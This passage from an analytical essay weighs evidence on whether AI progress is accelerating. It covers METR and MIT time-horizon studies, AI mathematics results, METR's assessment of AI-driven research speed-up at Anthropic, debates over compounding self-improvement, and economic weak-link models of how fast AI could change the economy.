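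The MIT researchers considered several possible reasons why their results differ from METR's. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data left its curve almost as steep. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could flatten the MIT curve, but those estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the kind of work probably matters more. METR's programming tasks usually have one correct result, while many different versions of a letter to a customer can be good enough.

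The study's way of judging success may also have flattened the curve. The prompt gave the models all the information they needed, their answers could be at most 700 words long, and evaluators read the answers without putting them to use. Few engineers could deliver two days' work in 700 words. If faults in long pieces of work are harder to spot by reading, the AI's real success rate would fall more steeply with length than the study found. According to the study, however, the word limit should have had the opposite effect, by making long tasks harder for the AI.

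The MIT study also gives a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate. METR's doubling time is similar, but similar doubling times can represent very different amounts of progress, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% in five quarters multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 a year. On the MIT curve, a task has to be about 20 times as long to cancel out that gain, and 20-fold growth in a year means doubling about every 2.7 months. On METR's steeper curve, a task only about twice as long would cancel it out, giving a doubling time of about 11 months. METR's tasks have in fact shown doublings of three to four months, so AI has improved several times as fast on them as on ordinary text work. Mertens and colleagues themselves prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

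### How sudden steps add up to a smooth rise

AI's abilities can improve steadily on average even when they improve suddenly on individual tasks. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, none of which AI can do at first. Every three months, it goes from always failing at one of them to always succeeding. Progress on a given task is then sudden, often after years of no change, but the share of the job's tasks that AI can do rises by five percentage points a quarter, reaching 100% after five years.

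GPT-5's results on METR's tasks fit this picture, because it either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon. The flat MIT curve also fits, since it shows that length is a poor guide to which office tasks AI can do, but it doesn't show that AI masters each task gradually.

A smooth total can also rise quickly. If AI mastered one task every month instead of every three, the chart for the whole job would look just as smooth, but AI could do the whole job within 20 months. An ocean tide comes in over about six hours, so "rising tide" describes something much faster than the rise of the sea. The MIT projection would take AI from 60% success to around 90% in about six years. The MIT paper presents this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. That is reasonable if AI research continues at its present pace, but progress could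 exceed the bound if AI substantially sped up the research. The data also end in 2025, before the strongest current models.

### ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics

Progress on some individual tests has been abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The rise on the standard setup took eight months, whereas going from 1% to 70% would have taken about 15 years at the pace at which AI improved on the MIT group's office tasks.

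The result is real, but the choice of test makes the jump look more typical than it is. The foundation designs its tests around things that people find easy and current AI can't do, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. Scores on its previous test, ARC-AGI-2, rose in a similar way, from 3% for an OpenAI model in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Someone who always tests the skill that AI is about to learn will see one sudden jump after another, even while average ability rises smoothly. The last 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 came from changing the software around the model, so a large gain on a test doesn't always require a better model.

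Mathematics is a more important case because nobody chose the problems in its contests to suit a test of AI. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, Google DeepMind's AI solved four of the six problems in 2024. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five in 2025. In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

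AI's improvement of one contest problem a year looks gradual only because the maximum is six. Within months, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. In 28 months, AI had gone from solving four contest problems to helping solve perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

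Part of the suddenness comes from mathematicians counting only complete proofs as successes. A system can therefore get steadily closer to proving a famous theorem for a year with nothing to show for it. AI also builds on human work. Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research the proof depends on. Other great problems remained open in late November, including P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

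Even so, these proofs are strong evidence about the pace of AI progress. In mathematics, AI went from school contests to historic research problems without any obvious pause. Forecasters could once reasonably have expected it to learn what textbooks contain and then slow down as it approached the best human work.

### What tests with clear answers leave out

So far, AI has progressed very fast only on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking makes a skill easier to measure. It also makes the skill easier to train, because a company can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it for correct solutions. Epoch warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

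Passing an automatic check isn't always enough, even in programming. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed all the tests in a popular benchmark. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR to use. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

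Results from real workplaces are similarly mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve checking training runs, but fail at about 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models.

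In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that such figures discredit the famous charts. He calculates time horizons at an 80% success rate of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, using data the companies published about their own staff's work. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those estimates predicted.

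Naam is right that METR's horizon isn't the length of office job that an AI can take over. But a short horizon at an 80% success rate doesn't mean AI is useless on longer work. When success depends only weakly on task length, a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon greatly. In the MIT study, the best models gave acceptable answers to more than 70% of 90-minute tasks, yet their 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. Real assignments can also be vague or impossible, which would keep even an expert below 80%. The slower growth that Naam found casts more doubt on the forecasts than the gap does, although four months is a short period for judging a trend.

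Judgement seems to be improving. A year earlier, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. By Faisal's account, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has reached "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, and people have to score them by hand, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgement as METR does for programming.

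## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. AI is now good at the first two and weaker at the third. If it already speeds up the whole process, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion has begun, and forecasters no longer have to rely on history and equations alone. Estimates of the effect range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because they measure different things.

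### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of research inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined test scores, staff numbers, the computing power used for training, and records of how employees used AI.

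The test scores included those of unreleased Anthropic models. A company can use a new model in its own research long before releasing it, so people who see only public releases may notice a speed-up late. METR therefore recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

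Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

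Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that criticising the redactions could reduce that access. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

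Anthropic's interests could have pushed the result either way. The company was two weeks from selling shares to the public, which gave it a reason to report fast progress. But its safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a warning threshold, so it also had a reason to report a smaller effect.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that a program or another AI can grade. The public part of the evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

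| Basis of the estimate | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. It allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. Changing the assumptions about difficulty produces the range of 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A sceptic could reasonably believe from the public figures alone that progress has barely sped up.

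METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do, which could make comparisons with them misleading.

It also matters whether progress has jumped once or has become permanently faster. Suppose AI used to gain 10 points a year on some index. A single jump of 10 points would put it one year ahead of the old trend and keep it there. If it instead began to gain 20 points a year, it would be ten years ahead after a decade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the newer internal models rule this out. After a single jump, later models should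 have improved at the old pace, but adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. A private version put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of its indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

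Under Anthropic's policy, the warning threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models may have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Such an early warning is much less useful if outsiders learn of it four months later.

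The rate of sea level rise takes about twenty years to double. If METR is right, the rate at which one company improves its models doubled in about a year. Even the lower estimate, a 1.4-fold increase, would be a much faster acceleration than the sea's.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It looked for other causes and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was probably the main cause by October 2026.

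The interviews supported both kinds of explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and much of METR's reasoning about it is redacted. The 80% is an informed guess that nobody outside can reproduce.

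Even if the claim is correct, AI less than doubled the pace of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, it would have reached 1.2 without AI. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out only faster growth in computing power for training, but companies also use chips for research experiments. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. His formula gives research labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power for research a weight of 0.45. If both grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the combined growth, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share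 below half.

His argument infers what Anthropic spent on experiments from what it had reason to spend, because the actual figures are private. One could also reply that AI deserves credit for the extra chips if its ideas made them worth buying. That is a fair account of last year, but it is less useful for forecasting an explosion, because Anthropic can't add the chips and electricity for more experiments as quickly as AI can write more code.

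The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The blogger suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have the same cause as OpenAI's, and that it came a year later because Anthropic took longer to learn to train reasoning models on a large scale.

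This explanation fits the timing well, and it would explain why progress looks less dramatic once other developers' models are in the data. It also partly fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part at first. A new training method should raise the rate of progress once, with an effect that eventually fades as researchers use up the easy gains, whereas if AI is the cause, each better model should speed up work on its successor. One year of noisy scores is too little to show which is happening.

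### What Anthropic counts

Five months earlier, Anthropic had reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as they did before AI agents could work on their own. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 cites other figures from the same document in *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026). By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from less than 10% in February 2025. Claude's best result on a fixed test of making programs run faster rose from a threefold to a 52-fold speed-up within a year.

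On one AI safety problem, agents based on Claude proposed the hypotheses, ran all the experiments, and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. Anthropic also used records of real research to compare the model's choice of next step with the one a person had made, and the model's choice was better 64% of the time.

In the safety problem, the agents had a score to raise, and AI already does best at that kind of task. The comparison of next steps is more interesting because AI has been weak at choosing what to try. But the records contain only what people did, so someone has to estimate how the alternative would have turned out.

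Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, still thinks it implies a large effect. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to the figure, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done.

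Eight times as much code would raise a researcher's output by much less than eightfold, but still by a lot. If coding has a weight of one-third in output and everything else has a weight of two-thirds, output doubles, because the cube root of eight is two. With a weight of one-half, output would rise 2.8-fold. The assumption about quality is the weak point, because AI often writes longer code than a person would, and people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

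Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey and found it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The October figures come from an even more informal poll, in which staff voted with emoji in the company's chat channels. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

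### Developers timed with and without AI

METR had already shown how wrong such impressions can be. In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

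In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with AI from late 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished 18% sooner with AI, though the range was from 38% sooner to 9% later. New recruits finished 4% sooner, with a range from 15% sooner to 9% later. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR believes that AI probably did speed the developers up, and by more than these figures suggest. Developers who gain the most from AI may refuse to take part in a trial that makes them work without it, or may leave out the tasks best suited to AI. Randomly assigning the remaining tasks can't correct for this. The problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to do without it.

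The trials are a poor guide to how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers today, because they involved different people doing different work with much weaker AI. But they show that skilled professionals can be wrong about whether AI helps them, even right after using it.

This likely has several causes. Waiting for an AI to finish is less tiring than writing code, so an hour of it can seem shorter. People also tend to remember the afternoon when AI saved them a week better than the many small delays spent correcting its mistakes.

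Reported speedups can also overstate the gain because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If an experiment takes one hour with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a researcher can truthfully report being 12 times as fast. But if the result was worth only three hours of work, the researcher would not have run the experiment without AI, and the real gain is at most threefold. This may apply to the Anthropic researcher who now tries far more ideas, because the ideas people used to skip were presumably less promising.

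Outsiders can avoid relying on self-reports by looking at what researchers publish. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. No company controls these records, which is an advantage over the evidence from Anthropic. But the study came too early to include the autumn's proofs in mathematics, where AI has plainly sped up discovery. The record of algorithms is the most relevant to AI research but also the least complete, because AI companies now keep their best methods secret, and even a discovery that doubled Anthropic's efficiency might not appear in it.

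### Why doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress

The measurements look much less contradictory when sorted by what they measure. The table converts changes in working time into speeds, where 1 means no change.

| What was measured | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, early 2025 | 0.84 | METR trial |
| Coding tasks, late 2025, same developers | 1.22 | METR trial |
| Coding tasks, late 2025, new developers | 1.04 | METR trial |
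| Code per Anthropic engineer, spring 2026 | 8 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff's view of their own speed, October 2026 | 12 | Brinsa |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models, October 2026 | 1.9 | Bot Mutiny |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how the last two figures could both be right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she starts from a doubling of overall progress and works out how much faster the researchers must have become to produce it.

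1. **From models to software.** Models improve because companies find better methods and because they use more computing power for training. Training has not grown any faster than before, so better methods must account for the whole speed-up. They would have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. **From software to researchers.** Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the supply of experiments has not grown faster, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives 4 to 9.
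3. **From last year to now.** Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Staying at double speed therefore takes more and more labour, and Cotra estimates that the figure has now reached about 10.

Suppose that better methods used to supply half of each year's progress and extra training supplied the other half. If training still supplies the same amount, doubling the yearly total requires methods to supply one and a half times the old total, which is three times what they supplied before. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they would need to supply 2.5 times as much as before.

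By the same reasoning, if AI doubles what researchers get done but leaves the number of experiments unchanged, better methods arrive only 1.4 times as fast. Better methods supply half of the progress in this example, so models improve about 1.2 times as fast. If researchers got twelve times as much done, models would improve about 2.2 times as fast, which is close to METR's figure.

Cotra describes a tenfold gain as a time warp, in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. She thinks this gain is more valuable than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. She finds it striking that her estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

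The match is weak evidence for her estimate, given the history of such self-reports. Her second step also assumes that computing power for experiments has not grown unusually fast, and Tadepalli thinks it probably has. If labour and experiments had both outgrown their old trends by the same factor, a factor of two to three would explain the speed-up in methods, and no squaring would be needed. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how much computing power it uses for research.

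### Whether the speed-up will build on itself

Cotra argues that the acceleration of AI research could now compound very quickly, and writes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

How quickly AI advances depends heavily on whether the speedup compounds. If AI progress stays at twice its old rate, progress that would have taken ten years will take five. If the rate instead doubles again with every two years' worth of progress at the old rate, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, the same progress will take less than two years.

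METR's findings on bottlenecks support Cotra. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's staff found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the finding as covering roughly the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or which bottlenecks it considered.

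METR reports that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to suggest that AI might do so soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

The best reply to Cotra comes from Tom Davidson, who takes METR's findings just as seriously. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he says there is now much stronger evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He thinks there is only moderately stronger evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that point until it produces superintelligence.

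Davidson reaches this view by dividing the feedback loop into three links.

- **Better models provide more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** A speed-up of about two has already happened without faster growth in computing power, so he rejects the extreme view that extra labour is useless without extra chips. Chips could still become the limit later.
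- **More research produces better models.** This link is slightly stronger than he had thought, because some of the recent progress came from finding that a new kind of training worked unusually well.

Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about the second link. Davidson assumes that only labour has accelerated. If Anthropic has also been buying chips for experiments unusually fast, the past year shows what labour and chips can do together, and is little evidence of whether labour could do the same without the extra chips.

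Cotra's own third step is also a reason for doubt, because AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. A rise in researchers' output from fourfold to tenfold therefore does not by itself mean that progress is still accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15% more research productivity per point on Epoch's index. At that rate, a twelvefold gain is enough only if Anthropic's models have risen no more than about 18 points since February 2025. They had already risen 16 points by the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has built several stronger models since then. Even if its staff are right that they work 12 times as fast, the company has probably not crossed the threshold.

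The scores so far don't show any compounding either. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's progress has followed a roughly straight line since late 2025, though a steeper one than before. But this is weak evidence against an explosion, because the first year of growth that leads to one looks much like ordinary growth.

Ramez Naam found that time horizons on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than METR's tests predicted. This is a more direct challenge, because if AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, it should also be getting rapidly better at its developers' work. METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks and says it is unsure how far that progress extends to messier ones. Much of AI research is messy, so models could keep improving quickly on tests while their usefulness to researchers grew slowly. That would weaken the first of Davidson's three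 links.

Naam's data come from one company, and most of the evidence for acceleration comes from another. But the main answer to him is that AI can save researchers a lot of time without completing long tasks reliably. A researcher who gives out dozens of 15-minute jobs a day and discards the failures can get far more done than one who works alone. This help has a limit, because somebody has to assign the jobs and check the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Getting past that limit would take AI that can both carry out research and judge it.

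Davidson thinks an explosion may or may not happen. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, so a decade's worth would take three to five years. He doubts society could cope with that.

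## How fast new abilities change the economy

If AI research keeps accelerating, AI may soon be able to do far more than it can today. But hospitals, courts and building firms may change more slowly, and they make up much more of the economy than AI companies do. This is the strongest argument for a slow singularity, because it could hold even if AI improved very quickly.

### Four stages from invention to reorganised work

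The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to its full effects into four stages:

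1. Invention: researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
2. Products: companies build something useful with it, such as a code editor with built-in AI.
3. Early adoption: people begin to use the products, for example to make simple apps of their own.
4. Adaptation: organisations, laws and habits change until people get the full benefit.

Progress in the laboratory directly speeds up only the first stage. Products take longer because they have to be reliable. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars drive in more conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than twenty years, because a bad driver can kill people and developers could expand their tests only in small steps. Many organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI product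 may have to learn it separately in each one.

Adoption and adaptation are slow because people have to change their routines and organisations have to change their structure, as factory owners did to use electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automating a task makes it cheaper, so the task becomes a smaller part of the economy while people move on to other work. They therefore don't expect AI to take over most of the economy at any one moment.

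The self-driving car is a good precedent for surgery or air traffic control, where mistakes are dangerous, but a worse one for translation or advertising copy, where a person can easily correct a bad draft. A forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, also objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. A capable AI might plan the reorganisation that its own adoption requires, whereas an electric motor could not help its owner redesign the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that most of the obstacles are outside the AI, and that a better model doesn't change the law or make a hospital's staff trust it.

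### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In September 2025 the two men answered their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so they don't count a disappointing model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 therefore don't refute their view, and only evidence about how people use AI can test most of their claims.

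They warn against confusing the release of a product with its use. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. This example supports their point that products matter as well as models, but it also shows that a single update can remove some barriers to adoption.

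The guide says in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct unless something like self-improvement causes a discontinuity. Even then, he said, nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

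Narayanan's best evidence comes from programming. In September 2026 he observed that AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies. The engineers still had jobs and their teams released software moderately faster, though people had expected engineers to become obsolete and output to explode. It was still unclear whether users were better off. He expects the same in most office work, even after AI can do every task that a manager can specify. He thinks people will do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to describe.

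In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take self-improvement more seriously than the 2025 essay did, and announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, though expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of their studies. They also say that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, researchers should ask whether regulators could make trials faster. People might therefore choose to shorten some of the delays that the 2025 essay described.

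### Weak links

Economists call the slow parts of a process its weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). (Charles Jones also devised the equation behind many models of self-improving AI.)

Suppose a house takes a firm 50 hours of office work and 50 hours of building. AI then makes the office work a thousand times faster but doesn't speed up the building. The office work now takes three minutes, so each house takes 50 hours and three minutes instead of 100 hours. If the office staff all become builders, the firm can build almost exactly twice as many houses. Making the office work a million times faster would save less than three more minutes per house.

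The gain is so small because extra office work can't replace a wall. It would be larger if the firm could substitute one kind of work for the other. In the table, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so. This is the same measure used in the discussion of chips and AI researchers. The table assumes that workers can move freely to the slow tasks.

| How easily fast work replaces slow work | Output when half the work is 1,000 times faster | Output when that half is infinitely fast |
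|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 32 times | No limit |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 500 times | No limit |

Aghion and his co-authors argue that growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Tasks that are easier to improve can shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, for example, machines enormously increased what one farmer could produce, food became cheap, and farming shrank to about 1% of the American economy. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1), an economy could automate a fixed share of its remaining tasks every year and still grow at a steady rate.

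Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later fitted a model of this kind to American history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In the model, automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. This suggests that automating most tasks need not transform the economy. But the model relies on a history in which machines never came close to doing all human work, and much faster automation would bring the gains sooner.

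### If machines could do everything

Weak links matter less as fewer tasks depend on people. The next table shows the house-building firm again, assuming no substitution between tasks, with different shares of the work becoming a thousand times faster.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

Speeding up the last 1% of the work raises output elevenfold. The same argument therefore implies slow change while people still do essential work and sudden change if no such work is left. Aghion and his co-authors recognised this, and in some versions of their model machines produce all new ideas and growth becomes infinite at a finite date.

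The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) explains in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people who expect superintelligence think it will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Forethought discusses a century of progress in a decade, and an "industrial explosion" after the intelligence explosion. In an industrial explosion, AI and robots do all physical work, including building more robots, so the number of workers no longer depends on how fast people have children.

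The growth rate of such an economy is the value that machines produce each year as a share of their cost, multiplied by the share of output that their owners reinvest, minus the share of machines that wear out. Suppose owners reinvest half of what the machines produce and 10% of the machines wear out each year.

| Time machines take to produce their own cost | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
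|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 2 years |
| 2 years | 15% | 5 years |
| 4 years | 2.5% | 28 years |

Full automation would bring explosive growth only if robots, factories and power stations were cheap compared with what they produce. If they were expensive, growth could stay close to its present rate. Those who expect explosive growth think AI would keep making this equipment cheaper, so the growth rate itself would rise.

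An Open Philanthropy study defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the prediction of such growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

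People may also choose to keep some essential work for themselves. Voters could insist on human judges, for example, even if AI judged better. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. But a company or country that removed such a bottleneck could grow much faster than its rivals, which would give them a strong reason to do the same.

Neither side expects AI to have replaced most workers already. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He says today's models lack basic learning abilities. Both sides would predict ordinary-looking economic statistics for 2026, so such statistics are weak evidence for either.

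### Adoption and productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The resulting gain in output per hour was between 0.1% and 0.9%. These figures are more than two years old and predate AI agents that could do much programming, but they show why the number of users is a poor measure of economic effect.

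The estimates imply that AI saved people about a quarter of the time they spent using it. If the saving stayed the same and people used AI for 20% of their working hours, output per hour would rise by about 5%. Spread over five years, that would add one percentage point to annual productivity growth. The computer boom that began in the mid-1990s added about one and a half percentage points. An economist looking at the national figures might see an improvement but be unable to say how much of it came from AI.

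National productivity figures reflect how widely and how well people use AI as well as what it can do, so they can't measure its abilities alone. They also miss some of the benefits. If AI helps a doctor catch a mistake, the patient is healthier, but the hospital may record the same output. Figures from individual firms can overstate the benefits. An engineer can produce eight times as much code, as engineers at Anthropic do, without customers getting eight times as much useful software.

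### The missing white-collar jobs

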